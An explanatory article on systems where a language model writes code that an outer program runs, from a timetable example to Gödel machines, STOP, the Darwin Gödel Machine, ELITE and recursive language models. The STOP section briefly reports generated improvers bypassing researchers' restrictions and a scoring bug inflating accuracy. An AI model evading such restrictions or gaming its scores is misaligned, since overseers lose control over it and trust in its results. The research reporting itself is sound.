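# Programs that have a model write the program they then run

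## How a program has a model write the program it then runs

A language model continues a piece of text. Source code is text, so an ordinary program can send a model the opening lines of another program, receive the rest, and run the complete program. The *outer program* holds the task, asks the model for code, and runs what comes back. The *inner program* is the one the model writes or finishes.

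This became practical once models could write working code. OpenAI's Codex, a model trained on public code from GitHub, appeared in 2021, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the use of formal languages for reasoning became popular after that. The preprint *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) gave the pattern its most general form. An outer program, Q, has a language model write an inner program, P, often by adding to Q's own text, and then runs P to get Q's task done. The paper is about agents, systems in which a model acts over many turns by reading files, running commands and so on, but the pattern requires only a model, an interpreter and a task.

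### Program text as data

A program in a file or a variable is data, a string of characters that another program can count, cut up or join to other strings. The text `6 * 7` is five characters long and does nothing on its own. Many programming languages have an operation, usually called *eval*, that runs such a string as code, so `eval("6 * 7")` returns 42. Lisp, a family of languages that goes back to 1960, represents programs as the same nested lists it uses for data, which makes programs especially easy to cut up and join. That is why SPELL, the language O'Connor built for the pattern, is a Lisp.

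The other ingredient is the call to the model. The outer program sends an unfinished program text, the *prefix*, and the model supplies text to go after it. The two joined together make the *completion*. (Many writers use "completion" for the model's part alone. O'Connor includes the prefix, because the prefix runs too.) A *self-call* does both things in order:

$$\text{self-call}(\textit{prefix}) := \text{eval}(\text{complete}(\textit{prefix}))$$

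`complete` sends the prefix to the model and returns the prefix with the model's text added to the end, and `eval` runs the combined text from its first line. The value of the self-call is whatever value that run produces, just as the value of `eval("6 * 7")` was 42. The "self" refers to the model. In O'Connor's setting, the model that receives the call has usually also written the program that makes it. The equation works the same way if a person wrote the outer program.

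O'Connor also writes it as a very small program, `let c = lm q in eval c`, which calls the model (`lm`) on a prompt q, names the reply c, and runs c. The program waits at `lm q` for the reply, then continues with c in that position. The part of a program that remains to be run once the current step returns a value is called the *continuation*. Here the continuation runs c, whereas in a chatbot it displays c on a screen.

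The model only produces text. The software around it, called the *harness*, builds its prompts, runs its actions and returns the results. For example, in *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025), the model writes a mix of plain-language planning and cells of Python. The harness runs the cells, keeps their variables for later turns, and reports how many tokens, how much computing time and how many steps remain. The exchange can last up to ten turns and ends when the model returns an answer in plain text.

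### Forty talks, eight rooms, five slots

Suppose a conference organiser has 40 talks to place in 8 rooms and 5 time slots. No two talks can share a room at the same time, and no speaker can give two talks at once. The rooms and slots make 40 places, so each place must take exactly one talk. There are 40! ways to fill them, about 8 × 10⁴⁷, which is far too many to go through. But a computer can test any single timetable in well under a second, because 40 talks form only 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs.

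The outer program holds the list of talks and the rules. The rules are the *specification*, the statement of what counts as the task done correctly, and the code that tests a timetable against them is the *checker*. A person writes both before the model produces anything. In rough outline the outer program looks like this:

```
talks  = read_file("talks.json")      # 40 records: number, title, speakers
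header = "def schedule(talks):\n"
prefix = rules_as_comment + header

repeat up to 5 times:
    completion = complete(prefix)     # the prefix plus the model's text
    if completion does not parse:
        prefix = as_comment(completion) + "# Syntax error above\n" + header
        try again
    plan   = eval(completion, talks)  # define schedule, call it on the talks
    faults = check(plan, talks)       # the rules, over all 780 pairs
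    if there are no faults:
        return plan
    prefix = completion + as_comment(faults) + header

report failure
```

The first prefix gives the rules and the fields of a talk record as comments, and ends after the first line of a function. The model fills in the body. Suppose it writes the obvious method, which takes the talks in order and puts each one in the first slot where a room is free and none of the talk's speakers are busy. If no such slot exists, the method uses any free place.

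The interpreter then parses the characters into a structure of statements or rejects them. A polite opening sentence from the model is enough to make parsing fail, and O'Connor's instructions to the model list "Sure, I'll help with that!" among the things not to write. Suppose this text parses. `eval` defines the function and calls it on the 40 records. The function places 39 talks without trouble, but the speaker of talk 40 also gives talk 12, which is in slot 4, and the only free place left is also in slot 4. The function puts talk 40 there anyway and returns its plan.

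The checker first confirms that all 40 talks appear in the plan, each with a real room and slot, because the pair tests alone would pass an empty timetable. It then checks the 780 pairs and finds that talks 12 and 40 share a speaker and a slot. The outer program rejects the plan and builds a second prefix from the entire first completion, a comment identifying the clash, and a new function header. The model then writes a version that backtracks. When a talk has no legal place, the function undoes earlier placements and tries others. In Python, a later definition replaces an earlier one of the same name, so the new function is the one that runs. Its plan passes, and the outer program returns it.

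A crash, or a run that exceeds its time limit, would also count as a fault and lead to another attempt. Retrying can't help if no valid timetable exists, as when one speaker gives six talks and there are only five slots. The cap of five attempts and the last line are there for such cases.

O'Connor's harness distinguishes more kinds of failed completion. If the model writes a function's name without its library's name, and only one library fits, the harness adds the missing name and reruns the program without calling the model. If the program parses but fails while running, the harness adds the error message to the program and sends it back for the model to continue. If the text does not parse, no working program can start with it, so the harness puts it in a new program as a quoted string, which the model can read and the interpreter ignores.

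### "Self-modifying", "completed" and "goal-oriented"

In its older sense, self-modifying code overwrites its own instructions in memory while it runs. For example, a routine on a 1960s IBM mainframe might open a file on its first pass, then change one of its own instructions into a jump so that later passes skip the opening. The programs described here rarely do this. The outer program creates a new text, often a copy of its own source or of an earlier completion with some lines added or removed, and runs the new text. The second scheduling program above is an edited copy of the first, which still exists unchanged, so anyone can compare the two to see what was modified.

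"Completed" means that the model continues an existing prefix, which specifies details such as the function's name and arguments. A single call to the model therefore usually writes only part of the program that runs. The prefix may contain completions from earlier calls.

Commercial models do not always continue a program directly. Most are offered through chat services, which take a message and return a reply, and a service may not let the caller write the start of the reply. Where a service does allow it, O'Connor's software puts the program's prefix there, so the model receives one continuous program. Otherwise the software sends the prefix as the user's message, removes any of it that the model repeats, and treats the rest of the reply as the missing remainder. In a variant, the model returns the remainder through a tool call, a structured form of output that chat services already offer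 for triggering outside software. O'Connor used tool calls in the main experiments and saw no difference between them and plain messages in preliminary tests.

"Goal-oriented" means that the inner program matters for what it achieves. The organiser needs a timetable, so once the outer program has a good one, it can discard the scheduling code, and it doesn't matter whether that code was elegant or fast. O'Connor takes the comparison from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself after proving that the rewrite is beneficial.

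### Why ask for a program when an answer would do

The outer program could instead send the model the 40 talks and request a timetable directly, and a strong model may well return a valid one. Of the several reasons to have the model write code anyway, exact computation has the most evidence behind it.

Language models are often good at proposing the steps of a calculation but unreliable at carrying them out, according to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026). In program-aided language, a method that Gao and colleagues published in 2023, the model only translates the problem into Python, and an interpreter computes the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the method scored 72% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 93% on Penguins, a set of questions about a small table of data. Much larger models of the time did worse. These results are old, and they don't show whether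 the gain came from writing the steps as code or from having a machine execute them.

In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of writing code from the effect of running it. They gave six models 1,113 problems from 40 tasks, which ranged from arithmetic and sorting to hard optimisation problems similar to the timetable. When the models reasoned in plain language, they got 17.21% right. When they wrote Python and then traced its execution in text, with no interpreter, they got 17.37%, a difference well within the noise. When a real Python interpreter ran the same code, the figure was 48.84%. So in this experiment the improvement came from running the code, not from writing the reasoning as code. The interpreter got the right answer where the model's tracing failed in 33.08% of cases, and the reverse happened in 1.61%.

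That gap is probably a different size for the strongest models of late 2026. Tong and colleagues used small or older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a better model should trace code more accurately. But the gap grew as the problems got harder, so a better model may only have the same trouble on larger inputs. Also, 48.84% is less than half. An interpreter executes a wrong program as exactly as a right one, so the timetable needs a checker even though a computer did the arithmetic.

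The size of the input is another reason to have the model write a program. To write the scheduling function, the model needs to know the format of a talk record but does not need to read every record. A conference with 400 talks has 79,800 pairs of talks, but the loop that goes through them is the same few lines however many talks there are. If the model had to produce the timetable directly, it would have to read and write more text as the number of talks grew, and each extra line would be another chance to make a mistake.

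A program is also reusable. If a speaker cancels the night before, the organiser can run the accepted scheduling function on the new list without calling the model again, and the checker will test the new plan as it did the old one. O'Connor's instructions teach the model to do this on a small scale by saving the test-suite command under a name and reusing that name after each edit until the tests pass.

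Finally, people and other programs can examine code. *Code as Agent Harness* argues that when a model reasons only in prose, the harness can do little to verify intermediate states, inspect execution or carry progress from one step to the next. The organiser can read the scheduling function before it runs, test it on a four-talk conference where the right answer is obvious, or print the partly filled timetable after each placement. The organiser can still run the 780 pair tests on a timetable that the model wrote directly, but if it fails, there is no procedure to check for the cause.

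These advantages shrink when nobody can write the rule down. Suppose the organiser also wants to keep talks on similar subjects out of the same slot. No loop can work out by itself whether two abstracts are similar, so the model's judgement is the natural tool. The outer program could ask the model about each of the 780 pairs, store the answers as data, and let code place the talks. For such cases, SPELL has a function that makes a plain-text call to the model and returns a result the program can use like any other value.

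## A successor as a means to a task, and a successor as an improvement

The conference organiser wanted a timetable, and the scheduling function was only a way to get one. Other people have a program write a program because they want the new program itself, perhaps because it runs faster or fixes more bugs. The two activities look alike from outside, since in both of them a program produces program text and runs it. Three questions tell them apart:

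- Who writes the new program?
- Who runs it?
- Does it pass by finishing the task, or by being a better program than the one before it?

In O'Connor's pattern, a language model writes the inner program, the outer program runs it, and success means finishing the task. Self-improvement can use the same arrangement, but the successor has to perform better than its predecessor.

### Generated code before language models

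The mainframe routine that turned one of its own instructions into a jump does not meet the authorship requirement, because a person planned the jump while writing the routine and the machine only carried out the edit.

A compiler writes a whole program by translating source text into machine code, but it usually doesn't run that program. Its output is also judged by a different standard, since it must do exactly what the source does. Just-in-time compilers, such as those in web browsers, come closer because they translate the busiest parts of a program while it runs and switch to the translation at once, in service of the user's current task. But the translation can't do anything the source didn't already specify.

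In MetaML, a language that Walid Taha and Tim Sheard described in 2000, the programmer decides what code to generate and when to run it. MetaML is a *multi-stage* language, meaning that one stage of a program can build the code for the next. Brackets around an expression turn it into code for later, an escape mark inserts one piece of code into another, and a `run` operation executes the result. The usual example is raising numbers to a power. A general function for xⁿ loops n times. If n is known to be 3 and the program has a million numbers to cube, one stage can unroll the loop into code that computes x × x × x, and the next can run that code on all of them.

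So a MetaML program can write and run another program only to compute the million cubes. But nothing is decided during the writing, because the programmer's generator fixes the output for every n, and anyone can reason about all the possible outputs by studying the generator. There is no such guarantee with a language model. In the timetable example, a person wrote the rules and the function's header, but nobody specified the method, and the second completion used a different method from the first. The pattern therefore needs a writer with some freedom over what the program does, and because of that freedom each completion needs its own check.

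Brian Cantwell Smith's 3-Lisp, introduced in his 1982 doctoral thesis, complicates the question of who runs a program. An interpreter runs the user's program, a second interpreter runs that interpreter, and so on without end, in a "reflective tower". A 3-Lisp program can supply code that runs one level up, where the program's own variables and continuation are data. O'Connor's pattern doesn't need a tower. O'Connor points out that its outer program calls an interpreter but does not implement one. Here, *running* the inner program means deciding that it should run and receiving its value. The organiser's outer program does both, although a Python interpreter executes the instructions.

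### Hutter's search through proofs

A program can also search for another program instead of having an author write one. Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, runs every possible program at once, gives a program of l bits a share 2⁻ˡ of the computing time, and tests each output. To factorise a number, it multiplies each proposed set of factors together and stops when the product is the original number. Nobody has to know anything about the program that finds the answer. But a program of only 100 bits, about twelve characters, gets about one step in every 10³⁰, and the method suits only problems whose answers are quick to check.

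Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, moved the test from the answer to the program. The algorithm starts from a specification, which may be a slow but correct program, and an input x. It then runs three processes side by side:

- One process, with 10% of the computing time, goes through all the proofs in a formal system. Whenever a proof establishes that some program p computes the required function on every input, and takes at most t_p(x) steps, the process adds p and its time bound to a list.
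- Another, also with 10%, works out the time bounds of the listed programs for the actual input and keeps track of the lowest.
- The last, with 80%, runs the program with the lowest bound found so far. It allows 1 step, then starts again with 2, then 4, 8 and so on, changing to a faster program whenever one turns up. When a run finishes within its allowance, the process prints the result and stops everything.

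For any program p that has such a proof, the total time satisfies

$$\text{time}(x) \le 5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

where time_{t_p}(x) is the time it takes to calculate the bound t_p(x), and d_p and c_p are constants that depend on p but not on x. The 5 comes from the schedule. With a doubling allowance, the run that succeeds may have an allowance of up to 2t_p(x) steps, and all the runs together then use at most 4t_p(x). At 80% of the computer's time, these take 5t_p(x).

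Hutter illustrates the result with the multiplication of two n × n matrices, or tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about 2n³ steps, and a known method takes a multiple of n^2.81. Nobody knew whether a method existed that needs only a multiple of n² log n. If one does, and has a proof, Hutter's algorithm can in theory multiply large enough matrices within five times that method's time bound, plus lower-order terms, even if nobody has discovered the method.

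The constants spoil it. Hutter estimates them as

$$d_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\,l(p)+l(t_p)}, \qquad c_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\,l(\text{proof})+1} \cdot O(l(\text{proof})^2)$$

where l is a length in bits. The exponential in c_p is there because the search may have to go through every shorter proof before it reaches the useful one. A proof of 1,000 bits would fit in 125 characters, far too few for a realistic proof that a program is correct and fast, and even then 2¹⁰⁰¹ is about 2 × 10³⁰¹. Since c_p does not grow with x, its share of the total shrinks as inputs get larger, but no computer could ever process an input large enough for that to help.

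Hutter's algorithm runs the program it finds, prints the answer for x and stops, so the program is a means to that answer. Yet the algorithm accepts the program because of what it would do on every input, and chooses it over others because it is faster. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, criticizes the algorithm for spending time on proofs about all inputs when only one is of interest. The algorithm also shows that the question about judging combines two separate matters, since the outer program may examine the program it finds but keep the answer.

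### The Gödel machine, step by step

Schmidhuber's own design searches for proofs too, but the proofs are about whether to replace the software that is doing the searching. The machine has a lifetime of T steps, during which it receives inputs and produces outputs, and some of the inputs count as reward. Its goal is a *utility function*, typically

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\!\left[\sum_{\tau=\text{time}}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

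Here s is everything in the machine's memory, including its software, Env is the state of its surroundings, and r(τ) is the reward at step τ. E_μ is an average over the ways the surroundings might respond. Utility is the expected total reward over the machine's remaining lifetime.

The initial software consists of an ordinary problem solver that deals with the environment and a *proof searcher* that runs alongside it. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the rewards, the resources that computing uses, whatever is known about the environment, and the initial software itself. Including the software's own description isn't circular, because a program can contain a full description of its own text, as quines (programs that print their own source) do.

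1. The searcher tries out short programs, each of which builds a proof line by line. The only instructions for adding a line copy in an axiom, apply a rule of inference, or record an observed piece of memory, so no incorrect line can get in.
2. Such a program can also write a candidate replacement for the software, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*.
3. A `check` instruction tests whether the last line of the proof is a *target theorem*, which has this form:

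$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (\textit{switchbit}(t_1)=1),\, Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1) \oplus (\textit{switchbit}(t_1)=0),\, Env(t_1)]$$

4. If so, and if time t₁ has not yet passed, `check` sets the switch bit to 1, waits for t₁, and hands control to *switchprog*, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The symbol ⊕ means "the same state, except for this bit". The machine switches to the new program if the bit is 1, and keeps its current software and goes on searching if the bit is 0. The theorem is that switching at t₁ brings more expected reward than not switching. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking takes time.

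It makes sense to switch to the first rewrite that is provably better, even though a better one could turn up an hour later. The proof has to show that switching now is better than not switching, which includes continuing the search and using whatever it finds later. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem makes this precise, provided that the axioms are consistent. The new program may not be the best possible one, but waiting for a better one is not worth the reward lost in the meantime.

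Two of Schmidhuber's examples show that the machine's rewrites need not resemble improvement in the everyday sense. In one, the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever as fast as possible, so the machine may delete most of its software, including its proof searcher. In the other, the machine controls an agent whose fridge is empty at 8 pm, and the shops close at 8:30. The machine has no time to optimise the route, but it may be able to prove that a small change of plan, leaving for the supermarket now, is better than going hungry.

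O'Connor's comparison holds insofar as both the Gödel machine and O'Connor's outer program produce a successor to serve a goal outside it. But the Gödel machine must prove, before it switches, that switching to the new software is better than continuing with the old. The organiser's outer program runs a completion without evidence that it is better than any alternative, and checks the timetable afterwards. *Switchprog* also takes over the machine permanently unless it hands control back, whereas the scheduling function returns a plan that the outer program can still reject.

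A better program and a better means to a task can be the same thing. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine has a fixed time to find a short round trip through points on a map, and it receives a single reward at the end that is larger for shorter trips. This is the machine's only task, so a rewrite is worth making only if it leads to a shorter trip. The machine still differs from the organiser's program in that its proof concerns the software, while the organiser's checker examines the result.

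No one has built a Gödel machine that works on realistic problems. Some good rewrites can't be proved good from the machine's axioms, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and others have proofs that are too long to find in time. A further logical difficulty, the Löbian obstacle, concerns whether a system can trust the proofs its successor will produce. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical reason. Whether a testing tool helps a coding agent depends on the task and on how the underlying model was trained, and a tool tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another. It's hard to imagine axioms from which anyone could prove whether the tool would help.

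### Improvers that call a model

When a language model writes candidate programs and test scores decide between them, self-improvement requires neither an endless search through programs nor a proof. *Self-Programming Artificial Intelligence Using Code-Generating Language Models* (Sheng and Padmanabhan, 2022) was an early attempt. They trained a small model to edit code that defines neural networks, then gave it the code that defined the model itself. In each of ten rounds, the model produced eight edited versions. The program around it trained each version briefly and kept the one with the lowest error, or the original if all eight did worse. The model's training examples were random changes to a single setting, such as the number of layers, so it only supplied variations, and the improvement came from selecting among them.

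Sheng and Padmanabhan also had such a model write networks for recognising images. After several rounds, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, rose from about 20% to 70%. The photographs already had labels, so nobody needed the networks' answers, and the experiment used them to choose a network. Sheng and Padmanabhan nevertheless describe the networks as sub-models through which the main model performs other tasks, which makes them sound like a means to a task.

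*Self-Taught Optimizer*, or STOP, made the two uses of a program easier to compare. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started from a *seed improver*, a short program that takes a piece of code s, a utility function u that scores code, and access to a language model L. It asks the model for several better versions of s and returns the one with the highest score. In symbols, s′ = I(u, s, L). The quality of an improver is then the average score of the code it returns over a set of tasks D, which Zelikman and colleagues call the *meta-utility*:

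$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u(I(u,s,L))$$

An improver is code too, so it can work on its own source, with the meta-utility as the score:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L)$$

The improver runs the same instructions, with different arguments, whether it is working on a puzzle solver or on itself. Its code therefore doesn't show whether its next output will be code for a task or a better improver, because that depends on the scoring function it receives.

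The results are now of historical interest. The main task was to predict a hidden property of bit strings from examples, some of which were mislabeled. Average performance over five runs rose during the first three rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4, but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Zelikman and colleagues then took an improver that GPT-4 had refined on this task and tried it, unchanged, on five other tasks. It beat the seed improver on all five, raising the score from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem of assigning facilities to locations.

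The score could also be wrong. In an early version, a generated program returned its predictions in an array of an unexpected shape, and the scoring code reported an accuracy of over 1,000%. A small share of the generated improvers also bypassed the researchers' restrictions. Zelikman and colleagues warn that even with a sound score, an improver that does better on the tasks is not necessarily better at improving itself.

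*Gödel Agent* (2024), by Xunjian Yin and colleagues, describes an agent that is both the improver and the program being improved. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the agent works by monkey patching, which means replacing a program's functions while it runs. This resembles the self-modifying code of the mainframe era, except that a model chooses the edits. *Gödel Agent* notes that the agent may lose the ability to understand its own code as it makes itself more complex, but the paper's experiments did not explore this possible limit.

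The Darwin Gödel Machine saves each successor as a separate program. It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a fixed language model to read, edit and run code. In each round the system picks an agent from an archive, and that agent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of itself. The new agent then attempts a set of programming problems. The system archives every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even one that scores below its parent, because a poor agent may have a good descendant. It is more likely to pick parents with high scores, and also those with few children so far. The archive as a whole can therefore improve even when a single successor is no better than its parent.

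Zhang and colleagues report that after 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%, and the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, both long out of date. A version in which the original agent wrote all the successors did worse, which suggests that the agents were also getting better at modifying agents. But the archive and the rule for choosing parents stayed as people had written them. A later system, Hyperagents, makes the modification procedure editable as well, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

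The bugs in SWE-bench already have fixes, so nobody needs the agents' solutions. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses those solutions to estimate how good an agent is, and then keeps the agent. The organiser instead kept the timetable and discarded the code.

### Current results

Scoring every new agent is expensive, and an agent may score well only because it suits the test problems. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, compared three systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants do, both used results on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, to guide their search. The third system, ELITE, used no task results. In each round it has the model write seven separate modifications of the same agent, read the code of those that work, and combine the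 compatible ones in a new agent. ELITE accepts that agent if it compiles, loads and passes a few tests of its basic operation.

All three systems started from the same agent and used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over three runs of each system:

| Agent | The 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
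| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |

The first column favors the two Gödel machines because the 60 tasks had guided their search. They gained almost nothing on the other benchmarks. ELITE improved on the 60 tasks without any feedback from them, so a close fit to those tasks may not explain the whole difference between the columns. But the two right-hand columns are better evidence of whether a successor is a better coding agent in general, and only ELITE made a clear gain there. ELITE also cost less and took less time, at about $8 and 4.9 hours per run against $45 and 43 hours for the Darwin Gödel Machine. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE again came last of the three on the 60 tasks and first on the others, although each rival had only one run.

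ELITE can improve even agents that run on stronger models. When Ren and colleagues started it from the established agent mini-swe-agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, the success rate rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on the 60 tasks and from 70% to 78% on SWE-bench Verified.

The third question doesn't suit ELITE well, because ELITE accepts a new agent without requiring it to finish a task or score higher than its parent. In one run of ten rounds, it accepted five new agents, and two of them made performance worse, which Ren and colleagues discovered only by testing the agents afterwards. The basic checks still matter, since without them the average over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. ELITE is nevertheless a self-improvement system, because each accepted agent becomes the starting point for the next round. A better question is therefore whether the outer program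 keeps the answer or the program the model wrote when the run is over.

### When a saved program becomes an improvement

The organiser might keep the scheduling function as well as the timetable, to reuse it after a cancellation. The function is still a means, now to a second timetable, as long as the checker tests each plan and the outer program can go back to the model when the function fails on a new list.

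Agents do this on a larger scale. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Live-SWE-agent, which writes and revises its own tools while it works on a software problem. The survey counts this as self-improvement, but a tool that the agent writes for one bug and then drops is a means to a task, like the scheduling function. Voyager, an agent that plays *Minecraft*, saves the programs it writes as skills to reuse. Each skill may have begun as a way past one obstacle, but the growing collection changes what the agent can do next, so the agent improves even if no skill replaces a worse one.

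Schmidhuber worked out a cautious form of reuse for the Gödel machine's proof searcher. When a short proof-building program succeeds, the searcher can freeze it, so that later programs may copy or call it but not change it. On the next proof, the searcher spends half its time on programs that begin with the latest frozen one and half on fresh starts. The search finishes sooner if the frozen program helps, and wastes at most half its time if it doesn't.

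That assumption turns a means into an improvement. One accepted timetable is good evidence about one list of talks. If the organiser stops checking the plans because the function has always worked, or removes the call to the model and makes the function a permanent part of the outer program, the organiser is relying on it to work for lists nobody has seen yet. Hutter's algorithm would require a proof that covers every list. The Darwin Gödel Machine would use a benchmark, and the organiser could make a small one by running two saved functions on the last ten conferences and keeping the faster. But if hardly anyone gave two talks at those conferences, the faster function may never have had to backtrack.

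## How much of the control flow the model writes

The scheduling function in the conference example sets where each talk goes. The outer program controls everything else, including the model's input, its number of attempts and when to stop. These are part of the system's *control flow*, the order in which its steps run and which ones it repeats or skips. In some systems, the model writes much more of the control flow than the inside of one function, up to every step between one model call and the next.

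### From one calculation to a batch of tool calls

Program-aided language and Program of Thoughts, a similar method from the same period, give the model the least control. The harness calls the model once, runs the code it returns, and takes the result as the answer. The code may contain loops and branches, but they only affect how it computes that answer. The scheduling function is a larger program of this kind.

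An agent has to act as well as calculate, and most coding agents do this in a loop called ReAct, named after a 2023 paper by Yao and colleagues. In each turn, the model picks an action, such as reading a file, from a fixed list. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to a log of everything so far, and sends the whole log to the model for the next turn. Suppose a conference organiser wants to know which of 50 speakers will arrive after their talks have started. The model has to request 50 travel records and read them all.

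CodeAct, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, has the model write its actions in Python, with the tools available as functions:

```
for s in speakers:
    trip = get_travel(s)
    if trip.arrival > first_talk(s):
        print(s, trip.arrival)
```

The code still fetches 50 records, but the model reads only the lines about late arrivals. This technique is now called *programmatic tool calling*, and *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) lists it among the features of popular coding agents. O'Connor found that GPT-5.4, which could organise its turns as it liked in SPELL, often chained tool calls, made one call depend on whether an earlier one had succeeded, or ran several in a single turn.

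With programmatic tool calling, the model's code determines which tools run during a turn, in what order and under what conditions. In CodeAct, that control ends with the turn, and the harness then adds the code's output to the record and calls the model again, whatever the code did.

### Code that calls the model

To keep similar talks apart, the organiser needs the model to compare all 780 pairs of abstracts. A ReAct agent may have a tool for passing work to another model call, but it has to write out every request, so it can realistically delegate only a few. If code can call the model, two nested loops can make all 780 requests.

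Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, built a system around this idea, mainly to handle inputs too long for a model to read. A Recursive Language Model, or RLM, works as follows:

1. The harness starts a Python session, stores the user's whole prompt in a variable, and adds a function that calls a model on any text.
2. The main model receives only a short description of the variable, such as its length and first few characters.
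3. The main model writes code, and the harness runs it. The code can search the prompt, cut it up, call a model on the pieces and keep the replies in other variables.
4. The harness adds the code and a short extract of its printed output to the main model's history. It then calls the main model again and returns to step 3.
5. When the code assigns a value to a variable named `Final`, the harness stops and returns that value.

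The model's code determines how many further model calls to make and what text each one receives. The harness still controls the main model's own turns, because step 4 is the same every time.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested the system with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls made from code. BrowseComp-Plus asks questions whose answers are spread over several of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires a judgement about nearly every entry in a long list, and OOLONG-Pairs about nearly every pair of entries. The scores are out of 100:

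| Method | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input length, in tokens | 6–11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| CodeAct with a search tool | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| CodeAct with model calls | 0.0 | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM without model calls | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
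| RLM, depth 3 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

At depth 1, the code can call an ordinary model. At greater depths, a call can start another RLM, which writes its own code.

On BrowseComp-Plus, most of the gain comes from keeping the input outside the model. The RLM reaches 88.0 even when its code makes no model calls, and OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scores higher than every RLM when it has the input in a file. GPT-5 alone scores zero there because the input exceeds its limit of 272,000 tokens. Model calls matter more on the other two tests. OOLONG-Pairs is the closest to the problem of similar talks, and GPT-5 alone scores almost nothing on it, even though the input fits easily within its limit. OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions, so the exact differences between depths are uncertain.

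### A script for the whole task

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can write a program that directs many other agents. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, the user describes a task, Claude writes a JavaScript file for it, and a separate runtime executes the file in the background. The script can call `agent()` to start one agent, `pipeline()` to start one for each item in a list, and `parallel()` to run a group at once and wait for them all. For the organiser's problem, the core of the script might look like this:

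```
const verdicts = await pipeline(pairs, pair =>
  agent(`Would these two talks draw the same audience? ${pair.text}`))
```

Without a workflow, Claude decides what to do next turn by turn, and each result goes into its context, the text it reads before replying. In a workflow, Claude makes those decisions while writing the script. The intermediate results stay in the script's variables, and only the final answer goes into Claude's context. So a model that writes more of the control flow may make fewer decisions while the task is running.

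The runtime sets limits that the script can't change. By default it runs up to 16 agents at a time, and it allows 1,000 in a single run. The 780 pairs would fit, but a conference with 46 talks has 1,035 pairs, so Claude would have to give some agents more than one pair. The script can't open files or run shell commands, so its agents have to do that work. Reading the clock or drawing a random number causes an error, which ensures that a script restarted after stopping halfway makes the same calls and can reuse the results it already has. If an agent in a pipeline fails permanently, the results contain `null` in its place. Anthropic's sample script discards these empty entries, and a timetable script that did the same would leave a pair of talks unjudged without anyone noticing.

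A user can save a successful script and run it again as a command. In the default permission mode, Claude Code shows the planned phases before a run and lets the user read the raw script.

STITCH, described in *Composing Task-Specific Agent Harnesses at Test Time with Reusable Primitives* (Kuang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), lets the model shape the harness without writing its code. A development model looked for recurring weaknesses in the failures of mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent, and wrote small control operations, called *primitives*, to correct them. One primitive gives the agent a map of the relevant files. Each primitive comes with a description of the tasks it suits and a contract that lists its inputs, outputs and dependencies. A primitive stays in the library only if it raises the success rate on development tasks.

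For each new task, a model reads these descriptions and chooses primitives. A deterministic compiler connects them to the original agent to form a harness, and checks that the harness can finish and that every loop has a limit. If the choices don't fit together, the model gets a chance to correct them. If that fails, the system uses the original agent unchanged.

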